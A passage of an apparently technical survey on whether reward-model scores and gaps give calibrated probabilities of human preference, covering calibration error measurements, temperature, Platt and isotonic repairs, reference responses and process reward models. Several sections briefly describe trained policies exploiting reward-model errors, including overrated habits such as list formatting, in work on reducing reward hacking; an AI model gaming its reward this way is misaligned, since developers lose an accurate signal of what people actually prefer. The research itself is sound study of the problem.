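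Willingness to pay gives a scale with equal steps because it is measured in money. Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. They motivate this with an impossibility proof, in which two models differ on two prompts and each model is better on one of them. Two developers can agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their labels would be identical, so no algorithm could use the labels to choose the right model for both developers. The proof assumes labels without random errors. If errors had a known and equal size, the size of each gap could be calculated from the choice frequencies. Whitfill and Slocum respond that frequencies may not reflect importance, as in the spelling example, and that real datasets usually have only one label per pair.

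The method assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a labeller at any level of spending. Because no money changed hands, it also has to assume that labellers would really pay what they say. It divides each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, which removes any real difference in how much labellers care.

In 401 cases, labellers chose between two models that differed on only three prompts. Training on the stated amounts selected the labeller's preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for DPO. In full-scale training, the two methods favoured the preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%), but when Whitfill and Slocum weighted the cases by willingness to pay, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The amounts helped mainly on the comparisons labellers cared about most.

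**Response times.** People tend to decide faster when one option is much better. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard model in psychology, a judge accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary, b for one response or -b for the other. The evidence drifts at a rate equal to the utility gap v. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the two resulting formulas:

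P(i beats j) = σ(2bv)

average decision time = b × tanh(bv) / v

Choices alone determine only the product of the judge's caution, b, and the utility gap, v, so a cautious judge who sees a small gap can choose A as often as a hasty judge who sees a large one. Decision times can distinguish the two. If A has a 2/3 chance of beating B, bv is about 0.35. If b is 1, the average decision then takes 0.96 units of time. If b is 2, the utility gap is half as large and the average decision takes 3.85 units.

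Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show how to estimate an unknown boundary from response times, even if each anonymous annotator makes only one choice. They assume that all annotators share the same boundary, which amounts to assuming a common temperature. Recorded times also include reading time, which Sawarni and colleagues note may depend on the text. Both papers set the noise in the evidence to one unit. Multiplying the noise, the boundary and the utility gap by the same factor would change neither the choices nor the times, so even with response times, the data give utility only relative to the noise in an annotator's evidence.

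In the experiment with the bars, response times did carry information about the size of the gap. They averaged 2.2 seconds for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest gaps, while a single choice revealed almost nothing about size. Preference data for language models have been less encouraging. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, trained reward models to rank comparisons by the strength of the preference, which requires only that a signal put them in the right order. They tested three signals on a dataset with 227 crowdworkers:

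- Response times didn't help, perhaps because they included time spent on other questions about each pair.
- Stated strength ("slight" or "clear") improved results on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.
- Agreement among four annotators improved them by 3.0 points.

But agreement is a choice frequency, so it measures the utility gap relative to the noise, just as a Bradley-Terry score does. The improvement shows that the reward model became better at picking good responses, which it can do without learning the utility scale.

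## Does a reward gap give the true probability that people prefer one response?

The sigmoid of a reward gap, σ(gap), is the Bradley-Terry probability that a judge picks one response over the other. The constant C(x) cancels in the gap and the sigmoid fixes the scale, so neither ambiguity affects this probability, but it can still be wrong. In measurements of reward models, the average error ranges from 0.1 to 20 percentage points, and most of these measurements compare the probability with something other than people's choices.

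### Which event the probability describes

The training labels determine which probability the model is predicting, namely the probability that a judge from the labelling population prefers the first response in a pair selected the same way as the training pairs. The model is calibrated if, across all pairs with the same reward gap, people choose the first response as often as the gap predicts. Suppose a reward model assigns a gap of 0.69, which corresponds to a probability of 2/3, to two equally common kinds of pair, and people choose the first response 95% of the time in one kind and 38% in the other. The average is about 2/3, so the model is calibrated at this gap, but 2/3 isn't the true probability for either kind. A dataset with one label per pair can be used to test only such averages.

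The probability also depends on who judges the responses. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) warns that treating an AI judge's labels as human ones can move the fitted rewards away from those that match human preferences. For example, suppose an AI judge has the same preferences as people, except that it adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the longer response. If A is longer than B and people pick A 67% of the time, the judge's labels give a reward gap of 1.19, which implies a probability of 77%. More labels from the same judge would not correct this error. The paper also notes that calibration holds for a particular distribution of pairs, and may fail on pairs that developers selected because they looked informative.

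How developers process the labels can also change which event's probability the reward gap gives. If three judges each independently choose A over B with probability 2/3, and the dataset keeps only the majority's choice, A wins with probability 20/27, or 74%. A model trained on these labels would learn a gap of 1.05, which is correct for a majority of three but too large for a single judge.

### Why training favours calibration, and why it falls short

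*From Approximation to Emergence* describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. Like any logistic regression, it uses a loss that rewards honest probabilities. If judges choose the first response with probability P and the model gives it probability q, the expected loss is

-P ln q - (1 - P) ln(1 - q)

The slope of the expected loss with respect to q is (q - P)/(q(1 - q)). This is negative when q is below P and positive when q is above P, so the loss is lowest at q = P. For A against B, where P is 2/3, the expected loss is 0.64 at q = 2/3, 0.69 at q = 1/2 and 0.84 at q = 0.9.

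With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible network would therefore learn the true probability for every pair, provided that some set of scores fits all these probabilities. When attention varies, there may be no such set. In the earlier example of a good, a middling and a bad response, the best-fitting scores were 0.98, 1.11 and 0. These scores give the good response a 47% chance of beating the middling one, although 60% of judges choose the good one.

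Noisy labels limit how confident a calibrated reward model can be on average. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) cites an agreement rate of 72.6% between the annotators for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Two independent judges agree on a pair of responses with probability p² + (1 - p)², where p is the chance that each judge picks the first response. At 72.6% average agreement, even a perfect model could predict at most about 84% of single labels. A calibrated model's average probability for its preferred response equals its accuracy, so a model that averaged 95% on such data would be overconfident.

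Overfitting produces this kind of overconfidence. Let g be the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. If we multiply every gap by a common factor and look for the factor with the lowest training loss, the original gaps are optimal only if

Σ g × (1 - σ(g)) = 0

Training widens the reward gaps on account of correctly ordered pairs and shrinks them on account of misordered ones. A network that memorises noisy labels misorders fewer training pairs, so its gaps grow. It makes more mistakes on new pairs, where gaps of the same size overstate the probability that people agree with it. For example, a model might give many new pairs a gap of 3, which implies a 95% probability, when people agree with its ordering only 80% of the time.

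### Measured errors

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups predictions into bins by probability and compares each bin's average probability with the observed frequency. If a bin has an average probability of 0.80 and judges chose the first response in 74 of its 100 pairs, the absolute difference is 0.06. The ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

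Preference datasets usually list the chosen response first, so without reordering, the first response would win 100% of the time in every bin. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward models' uncertainty, therefore adds a second copy of each pair with the order and the label reversed.

A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. On a symmetrical dataset like this one, a model that gave every pair a probability of 50% would have an ECE of zero.

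*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tested a public reward model from OpenAssistant on human preferences between summaries. It measured how often people had chosen the higher-scoring summary and compared this with the model's confidence. It then repeated the test after machine-translating the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

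| Prompts | Summaries | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

The error was substantial even in English. Translating the summaries raised it further, but translating only the prompts lowered it. The test on translations assumes that people would still prefer the same summaries after translation.

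LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced random words in the summaries. With small changes, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With large changes, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original text. But many of these summaries were close to nonsense, and LeVine and colleagues doubt that the original labels still applied to them.

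Other tests use benchmarks that label one response in each pair as better. *RewardUQ* tests models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 62,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated labels. It kept only settings with an ECE of at most 0.05 on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. On the benchmark RewardBench, the ECE stayed below 0.1 for every method it compared. The smaller model's probabilities clustered around 50%, and the model was slightly overconfident when it favoured one response.

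These results don't show how well the probabilities match people's choices. Suppose a benchmark contains many pairs like A and B and always labels A as better, and two thirds of people would agree with each label. A model whose probabilities matched people's choices exactly would give A a 67% chance each time. The benchmark counts A as the winner every time, so this model would have an ECE of 0.33 and appear badly underconfident.

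*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) measures something further from a reward gap. Its model gives each response a probability distribution over ratings from 1 to 9. The probability that response i beats response j is then the chance that a rating drawn from i's distribution exceeds one drawn from j's:

P(i beats j) = Σ P(i gets rating s) × P(j gets a rating below s)

This leaves out ties. If two responses are each equally likely to get any of the nine ratings, each beats the other with probability 4/9, and they tie with probability 1/9.

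To measure calibration, the developers grouped the ratings into bad (1 to 3), normal (4 to 6) and good (7 to 9), and compared them with labels that GPT-4o and people had checked. On RewardBench, the ECE was 26.7% for the baseline, Qwen-2.5-32B, and 10.6% for the new model, which fell to 5.2% after additional training on the three quality levels. But the labels record quality, not which of two responses people preferred. The comparison also includes no Bradley-Terry model, so it doesn't show that ordinal ratings give better preference probabilities than reward gaps.

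"Calibrated" can also refer to something other than pairwise preference probabilities. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tests the probability of the top choice among four responses. *InfAlign* (2024) checks whether a response's score matches its rank among 100 responses to the same prompt.

### Three ways to repair the probabilities

If the gaps are in the right order but are the wrong size, developers can correct them without retraining the network. They collect labelled pairs that the network hasn't seen, calculate the gaps, and fit a function that turns each gap into a better probability. They should then test the function on a separate set of pairs.

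**Temperature scaling** divides every gap by the same positive number t, chosen to minimise the average loss:

P(i beats j) = σ(gap / t)

In the overfitting example, the gaps were 3 but people agreed with the model only 80% of the time. Since σ(1.39) = 0.8, the best t is 3/1.39, or about 2.2. If every gap is too large by the same factor, dividing by t corrects all the probabilities. It never changes which response scores higher, so it can't improve accuracy.

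*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models that judge whether content is harmful, found that every general-purpose model it covered was overconfident, with best-fitting temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0. Temperature scaling, which adjusts only a single number, reduced the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The models classified single items, so these figures may not carry over to reward gaps.

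The fitted probability is still the probability of whatever event the labels record. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that developers usually fit t to a single "correct" label per item, even where people disagree. Its test data include sentence pairs with 100 human judgments each. If those judgments split almost evenly, a confident prediction is miscalibrated even if it matches the majority's choice. Fitting a reward model's temperature to majority votes causes the same problem.

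**Platt scaling** fits a factor a and a shift b:

P(i beats j) = σ(a × gap + b)

The shift b is hard to justify when the order of the responses is arbitrary. If a is 1, b is 0.5 and A's gap over B is 0.69, then A has a 77% chance of beating B. Reversing the order gives B a 45% chance of beating A, so the two probabilities add up to 122%. Two responses with equal scores would each have a 62% chance of beating the other.

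If the dataset contains every pair in both orders, the best shift b is zero. A pair and its reversed copy together contribute -ln σ(ag + b) - ln σ(ag - b) to the loss, which is the same for b and -b. Because the loss is also convex, it is lowest at b = 0. Platt scaling then reduces to temperature scaling with t = 1/a.

A shift does make sense if "first" means the response that judges saw first. The shift then measures how much judges favour that position, and developers should remove it when they want a probability that doesn't depend on the order in which the responses appear.

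In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used Platt scaling on a reward model trained on 186,000 chatbot conversations. They had an AI classify users' follow-up messages by satisfaction, and trained the model to predict four levels. Its score is the expected level, between 1 and 4, so differences between scores aren't Bradley-Terry gaps. Among benchmark pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.2, the higher-scoring response was correct 87% of the time, although the sigmoid of 0.2 is only 0.55.

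Peng and colleagues fitted a and b on half of the pairs in the "normal" part of RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, and tested them on the other half. The ECE was 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, an existing reward model. The labels are again the benchmark's designated answers, so 2.76% is the error in predicting when the model picks the designated answer. It doesn't measure how often people would prefer the higher-scoring response.

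Platt scaling on the size of the gap, ignoring its sign, gives the probability that people prefer the higher-scoring response. A shift then no longer makes the probabilities for the two orders of a pair inconsistent, but it still creates a jump where the gap is zero. With a shift of 0.5, a response's chance of being preferred would jump from 38% to 62% as its score overtook the other's.

**Isotonic regression** allows any function that never decreases as the gap grows. Suppose that there are 100 labelled pairs at each of three gaps:

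| Gap | First response wins | Isotonic probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 60% |
| 1.0 | 72% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 68% | 70% |

The win rate drops as the gap rises from 1.0 to 1.5, so the method merges those two groups and assigns both their average win rate. It continues merging neighbours until no decrease remains. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, also requires the probability at -gap to equal one minus the probability at gap, so that swapping the two responses gives consistent probabilities. Yamasaki notes that the fitted probabilities can reach exactly 0 or 1, which makes the log loss infinite if a result assigned probability 0 later occurs.

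Isotonic regression can also produce probabilities that no set of Bradley-Terry strengths fits. If A leads B by 0.5 and B leads C by 1.0, then A leads C by 1.5. The table gives these comparisons probabilities of 60%, 70% and 70%. But under Bradley-Terry, the odds of A over C must equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C, which would require a probability of 78%. Temperature scaling avoids this problem because the gaps still add up after each is divided by t.

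Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) compared the two repairs in *Rewarding DINO*, using a model that scores camera images of a robot's progress on a task. They trained it on pairs of images with a logistic loss like the one for Bradley-Terry reward models. The labels record which situation had the higher reward in a simulator, so no human preferences were involved. They fitted each repair on part of the evaluation data and tested it on the rest. The ECE was 0.043 with temperature scaling and 0.001 with isotonic regression, so a single factor evidently captured nearly all of the relationship between gaps and outcomes, but not the whole of it.

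None of these repairs can recover C(x), because they use only the reward gap, and C(x) cancels in the gap. Changing C(x) therefore doesn't affect any of the fits or the ECE. A reward model can give perfect preference probabilities even if all its rewards for a given prompt are shifted by an arbitrary constant.

The offset can, however, distort estimates of how uncertain a probability is. *RewardUQ* covers ensembles, in which several networks score the same response and the spread of their scores is used to measure uncertainty. If two networks both score A 0.69 above B but their offsets differ by 10, the standard deviation of A's scores is 7.1. Adding and subtracting one standard deviation for each response would then allow A's chance of beating B to be almost anything between 0 and 1, even though both networks give the same probability. The ensembles in *RewardUQ* therefore use the same kind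 of centring penalty as Eisenstein and colleagues.

### New prompts and further training

Temperature scaling fitted on one set of pairs can fail on another, even if the reward model hasn't changed. Suppose a model gives many pairs of programs and many pairs of poems a reward gap of 1.39, which implies a probability of 80%. People prefer the higher-scored response 80% of the time for programs but only 67% of the time for poems. If both kinds are equally common, temperature scaling changes the probability to about 73%. The model is then calibrated on the mixture, but underconfident about programs and overconfident about poems. If users later ask only for poems, its probabilities will be about seven percentage points too high. Fitting a separate temperature t for each kind of prompt would help, but it requires enough labels for each kind.

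Krack and colleagues' model failed more severely on a new task. It ranked 93% of pairs correctly on average, but only 51% on closing a drawer, a task missing from its training data. They attribute this partly to the simulator's rewards for that task, which were mostly all-or-nothing. A calibrated model would give probabilities near 50% for such pairs. Dividing the reward gaps by a factor fitted on familiar tasks would achieve this only if the gaps on the new task were already close to zero.

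*Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* notes that the preference data stay fixed while the policy's outputs keep changing during training. The policy moves towards high-scoring responses, including those that the reward model overrates. Overrated responses become more common than they were in the labelled pairs, so a temperature fitted before training corrects too little.

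Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, found signs of this in five reward models. They scored answers from many language models to 805 prompts and compared the results with ratings from Chatbot Arena, which come from human votes. The ratings imply a win rate for any two language models. If a reward model's probabilities are right, the average of σ(gap) over the prompts should match it:

average of σ(score of model O's answer - score of model R's answer) ≈ P(O beats R)

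The reward models overrated several language models that had undergone preference optimisation. The largest mismatch involved Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model trained this way, against GPT-4o-mini. Zhu and colleagues calculate the mismatch degree by dividing the difference between the predicted and human win rates by the larger of P and 1 - P, where P is the human win rate. It ranged from 0.162 to 0.639 across the five reward models. If the human win rate were 40%, for example, a mismatch degree of 0.639 would mean that the reward model predicted 78%.

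This test uses human preferences, but it only compares whole language models. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in the average, so a close match wouldn't show that the individual probabilities are right. A large mismatch is stronger evidence of miscalibration, because calibrated probabilities must have the right average. Part of the mismatch could still come from differences between the 805 prompts and those that Arena users write. For the reward model with the largest mismatch, the figure also varied by type of prompt, from 0.322 for mathematics and reasoning to 0.894 for factual questions. This is another reason to doubt that a single correction would work for all prompts.

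Temperature scaling can't correct a gap that has the wrong sign. A probability of 78% corresponds to a gap of 1.27, and dividing 1.27 by any positive number leaves the probability above 50%. Zhu and colleagues instead add an offset Δ to the scores of the overrated model's answers, and choose Δ so that the average win rate matches the human one. If every gap were 1.27 and the human win rate were 40%, Δ would be about -1.67. Unlike C(x), Δ applies to only one of the two responses, so it doesn't cancel. Δ can't be determined from the gaps alone, so the method depends on the human ratings.

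Zhu and colleagues then relabelled answers to 20,000 prompts according to the adjusted scores and trained the reward models further. The model with the largest mismatch improved from 69.9% to 71.5% on RM-Bench, compared with 70.0% after training on unadjusted labels. The mismatch also fell for two language models that hadn't been part of the adjustment.

The new labels record only which adjusted score was higher, so a 51% preference gets the same label as a 99% preference. Training on them can therefore correct the direction of a bias and still leave the reward gaps too large. The adjustment may also have overcorrected for style. Before the adjustment, emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in chosen answers as in rejected ones, and afterwards only 0.6 times as often.

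A more direct remedy is to collect new human comparisons between the current policy's responses and fit t again. Developers would have to repeat this as the policy changes. They would also have to retrain the reward model wherever people consistently prefer the lower-scoring response.

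## Can one response's score be read as the probability that it is good?

A single Bradley-Terry score doesn't give a probability without another response to compare it with. The sigmoid of A's score, σ(1.79) = 0.857, is the probability that A beats C, because C's score happens to be zero. It isn't the probability that A is good. Adding 5 to all three scores would fit the comparisons equally well but change the sigmoid of A's score to 0.999. Requiring the scores to sum to zero would make it 0.70, and requiring the strengths to sum to one would make it 0.375.

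In general, σ(r) is the probability that a response beats a hypothetical one with a score of zero. Training doesn't determine how good that hypothetical response is, and its quality can vary from prompt to prompt because of C(x). *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) applied the sigmoid to the raw scores of Skywork-Reward-V2, a public reward model, on tasks with checkable answers. The resulting probability was 0.90 where only 47% of the answers were correct.

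### Naming a reference response

The usual repair is to choose a reference response to the same prompt and calculate

P(y beats y_ref) = σ(r(x, y) - r(x, y_ref))

If B is the reference response, the probability of being preferred to it is 2/3 for A, 1/4 for C and 1/2 for B itself. Each probability depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the prompt-dependent constant C(x) cancels. The probabilities are only as accurate as the reward model's pairwise calibration.

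"Good" now means that a judge would prefer the response to the reference, so almost any response counts as good if the reference is weak. If the reference gets a medical question dangerously wrong, a slightly less dangerous answer could have a 90% probability of being good. Subtracting the prompt's average score would also remove C(x), but the sigmoid of the result would again be the probability that a judge prefers the response to an imaginary one, in this case one with the average score.

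### Training on the probability of being good

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use this definition to decide what reward RLHF should maximise. They start from a goal: the trained policy should produce the responses that the reference policy would produce, given that the response is good. By Bayes' rule, that distribution is

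π(y | x, good) = π_ref(y|x) × P(good | x, y) / P(good | x)

With β = 1, the best policy under the RLHF objective is proportional to π_ref(y|x) × exp(reward), so it matches this distribution if the reward is ln P(good | x, y). When "good" means beating the reference response, the reward to maximise is therefore

ln σ(r(x, y) - r(x, y_ref))

Wang and colleagues call this the log-sigmoid-centred (LSC) transformation.

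Suppose again that the reference policy produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and that B is the reference response. Multiplying these by the probabilities of being good, 2/3, 1/2 and 1/4, and normalising gives 0.18, 0.41 and 0.41. A developer could get the same distribution by sampling from the reference policy, asking a judge to compare each sample with B, and keeping only the samples the judge prefers. C remains common because the reference policy produces it often and judges prefer it to B a quarter of the time. With β = 0.5, the probabilities of being good are squared, and the policy becomes 0.28, 0.48 and 0.24. This is equivalent to keeping a sample only if two independent judges prefer it to B.

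The transformation matters most for responses far better than the reference. Wang and colleagues consider two responses that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. Their odds are 99 to 1 and 999 to 1, so with β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about ten. Training on transformed scores multiplies it by only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. A learned reward model probably can't distinguish the two reliably, so the tenfold shift would mostly amplify its errors. For responses far worse than the reference, ln σ(z) is almost equal to z, so improvements count nearly as much as they do with raw scores.

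Both the centring and the log-sigmoid are necessary. Centring alone changes only C(x), so it doesn't affect the best policy, and Wang and colleagues found that it didn't change their results. Applying the log-sigmoid to uncentred scores gave worse results than using the raw scores. We would expect this, because a non-linear function makes the policy depend on the free offset C(x).

Choosing a reference means judging what counts as good enough. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting policy and estimated the 85th percentile of their scores. This reference is a score, not an actual response, and it sets a different standard for each prompt. If the starting policy always fails on a prompt, the 85th percentile still corresponds to a failed response.

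### Several reward models and the logical AND

Developers often want a response to be good in several ways, such as helpful and harmless, and have a reward model for each. Adding the transformed scores gives

ln σ(gap_1) + ln σ(gap_2) = ln(P(helpful) × P(harmless))

where each gap is measured from that reward model's own reference response. If the two judgments are independent for a given prompt and response, the product is the probability that the response is good in both ways. The sum therefore acts as a logical AND.

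Adding raw scores lets strength in one property compensate for weakness in the other. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each property, while another has a 45% chance on the first property and 99% on the second. The odds multiply to 81 for both responses, so their raw score gaps from the reference have equal sums. The probabilities multiply to 0.81 for the balanced response and 0.45 for the other, a ratio of 1.8, so the transformed sum favours the balanced response.

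We can't test the independence assumption with separate reward models, since each covers only one property. The assumption makes little difference in this example. However the two properties depend on each other, the balanced response is good in both ways with a probability between 0.80 and 0.90, and the other with a probability between 0.44 and 0.45. The assumption matters more for a response with a 70% chance of being good on each property, which could be good in both ways between 40% and 70% of the time, while the formula gives 49%.

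Wang and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with 220-million-parameter reward models and a small version of Google's PaLM 2 as the policy. At every KL distance from the starting policy, transformed scores produced higher win rates than raw ones, as judged by two larger models. Policies trained on transformed scores also relied less on two habits that the reward models overrated, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. When the researchers combined helpfulness and harmlessness, the transformed sum beat the best weighted sum of raw scores, even when they picked the best of several samples instead of training the policy. The AND rule therefore helped separately from any protection against over-optimisation.

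A later comparison by Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, was less favourable to the LSC transformation. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters on several versions of the reward and used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to compare the results with the starting policy. The length-adjusted win rates were 0.1% for raw scores, 47.6% for the LSC transformation and 70.8% for their own method, which uses the probability σ(r - r_ref) itself as the reward. With the logarithm, a fall from 100% to 50% lowers the reward as much as a fall from 2% to 1%, whereas with the plain probability it lowers the reward fifty times as much. But they report a single KL coefficient, 0.005, for methods that put rewards on very different scales. Wang and colleagues had matched policies by KL distance instead, so the two studies don't test the same thing.

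Fu and colleagues also found that using σ(r) without a reference did substantially worse than using even a single reference response. As training progressed, the average of σ(r - r_ref) followed the win rate measured with DeepSeek-V3 until it reached about 0.8, after which the relationship weakened. A reference response removes the offset, but the probability can still be wrong when the policy exploits the reward model's errors.

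### Comparing with a whole policy

A single reference response can be unusually good or bad. Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, instead use a response's average chance of beating samples from the reference policy. Their method, CaPO, trains image generators. It produces N images for a prompt and gives image i the reward

average of σ(r_i - r_j) over the other N - 1 images j

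In the running example, A's average win rate against the reference policy is 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.67 + 0.6 × 0.86, or 0.76. Lee and colleagues prefer this average to a raw score because it has a clear meaning and always lies between 0 and 1, which helps when several reward models have different ranges.

The probability still depends on which reward model computes it. Lee and colleagues trained the image generator SDXL with a reward model for visual appeal. The new images beat the original generator's 83.1% of the time according to that reward model, but only 49.6% of the time according to one that checks whether the image matches the prompt.

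*InfAlign* replaces the win probability with a quantile, the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower than the given response, with ties counting half. A scores higher than B and C, which make up 90% of the reference policy's responses, and ties with the other 10%, which are also A, so its quantile is 0.95. The quantile depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score leaves it at 0.95, although A's average win rate rises from 0.76 to 0.87. The quantile is what the average win rate would be if judges always picked the higher-scoring response.

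*InfAlign* calls this quantile the "calibrated reward", but "calibrated" here doesn't mean that it matches human frequencies. Suppose A, B and C had scores of 0.02, 0.01 and 0. Judges would be almost indifferent between them, but A's quantile would still be 0.95. Conversely, a reward model with perfect preference probabilities would usually fail *InfAlign*'s calibration test, which checks whether scores equal ranks.

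The quantile is instead useful for comparing responses with those of the reference policy. Its average over a new policy's responses is that policy's win rate against the reference policy, with the reward model as the judge. It also gives the chance that a response is the best of several samples. Ignoring ties, a response at quantile 0.95 outscores three random responses from the reference policy with probability 0.95³, or 0.86. Developers have to estimate the quantile from samples. With the 100 samples per prompt that *InfAlign* uses, the paper's error bound guarantees with 95% confidence only that every estimate is within 0.14 of the true quantile.

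Neither the win rate nor the quantile can show that a policy is bad at a prompt, because the reference policy's responses always have an average win rate of 1/2 against each other and an average quantile of 1/2. If a policy has many possible responses and no ties, 10% of its responses to every prompt have a quantile above 0.9, whether they are all excellent or all useless.

### Letting judges reject everything

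Judges can supply an absolute standard if they have the option of rejecting every response. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, treat "reject all" as one more item in the comparison and set its score to zero. A response's score R is then the log-odds of choosing it over rejection, and σ(R) is the probability that a labeller accepts it when it is the only response offered. If "reject all" had a strength of 2 in the running example, A's chance of acceptance would be 6/8, or 75%, and C's would be 1/3, or about 33%. If it had a strength of 20, A's chance would fall to 23%, although the probabilities for comparisons between A, B and C would stay the same.

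| Reading of the score | A | B | C | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid of the raw score, with C at zero | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.50 | the arbitrary offset |
| Chance of beating B | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.25 | the reference response |
| Average win rate | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.39 | the reference policy and the scale of the scores |
| Quantile | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.30 | the reference policy and the order of the scores |
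| Chance of acceptance, if "reject all" has strength 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.33 | the labellers' standard for the prompt |

Developers must keep the rejections in the data at their natural frequency. Discarding half of them would add ln 2 to every score, which would raise an estimated 50% chance of acceptance to 67%. Rho and Lee note that HelpSteer2-Preference, a public dataset, included a label for "neither response is valid", but its creators removed the examples with that label before training.

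Rho and Lee tested the idea by generating film reviews, with a sentiment classifier in place of human labellers. Choosing the highest-scoring of several samples increased the number of bad reviews the reward model wrongly accepted, from 104 in 1,000 prompts with one sample to 210 with 32. The highest of many scores is especially likely to be an overestimate, so σ(R) is too high for a response selected this way. Raising the acceptance threshold as the number of samples grew, and drawing them in two batches of 16, reduced the wrong acceptances to 63. The simulated labellers made exactly the kind of errors the model assumes, so the experiment does not show whether real labellers have a stable standard for rejection.

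### When the labels record correctness

A score trained on labels for single responses, such as "correct" or "incorrect", has no arbitrary offset. Wang and colleagues point out that the usual loss for such labels makes the score r an estimate of the log-odds that the response is good, so σ(r) estimates the probability of the labelled event without any reference response. This estimate can still be miscalibrated.

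Process reward models score partial solutions to a problem one step at a time, and developers often read the score as the probability that the solution will end in a correct answer. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tested this reading for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They took partial solutions by six language models, had the model that wrote each one complete it many times, and counted the correct answers. The expected calibration error ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and from 0.24 to 0.51 on the harder problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Most of the errors were overestimates.

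The error matters when developers use the probability to decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a 99% chance of at least one success requires ln(0.01)/ln(1 - p) attempts, rounded up, which is 7 for p = 0.5 and 44 for p = 0.1. With the original scores, this rule allowed only about one attempt per question, and a Llama model with one billion parameters solved 23% of MATH500, compared with 48% when it always made 64 attempts per question. After Park and colleagues retrained the reward model's output layer to predict measured success rates, the model solved 46% with 64% as many attempts as the fixed 64 per question.

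Part of the problem is that the event depends on who finishes the solution. A correct first step may give a strong model a 90% chance of success and a weak one a 10% chance, but the reward model sees only the text and must give both the same score. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate the two sources of error:

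score - q_2 = (score - q_1) + (q_1 - q_2)

q_1 is the success probability of the policy that generated the training labels, and q_2 is that of the policy now in use. For example, if the score is 0.80, with q_1 = 0.75 and q_2 = 0.40, the reward model's own error is 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05, and the change of policy adds 0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35. In the paper's experiments on problems with images, errors were centred on zero for familiar kinds of problem when the policy stayed the same. When a weaker model completed the solutions, the scores were too high on average, even for familiar kinds of problem.

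Temperature scaling and isotonic regression can't fully fix this, because they assign equal probabilities to equal scores. Park and colleagues found that these methods helped when a reward model overestimated every case in a similar way, but usually failed on AIME. Their method also uses the problem and the partial solution, and reduced the largest error on AIME from 0.51 to 0.07. For reward models that already rank solutions reliably, *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) reports a further improvement from a different way of predicting the range of success rates.

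### Comparing judges with equal numbers of labels

Agnihotri and Kapoor compared three ways of getting a probability that a finished answer is correct. The first uses the scalar score from Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on preferences. The other two ask a language model with about 27 billion parameters whether the answer is correct. The "softmax judge" uses the probabilities that the model assigns to its next word, while the "decision model", which their company built, has an extra output layer trained to choose among options. Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated each method on the same 100 labelled examples.

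They measured the results by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. On answers from the benchmark PPE, the decision model scored 0.184, Skywork 0.217 and the softmax judge 0.222. Always predicting 47%, the overall rate of correct answers, would score 0.249, so the calibrated Skywork scores carried only a little information about correctness. Skywork's ECE was 0.073, not much worse than the decision model's 0.058. Calibration made all three sets of probabilities roughly accurate on average, but they still differed in how well they distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

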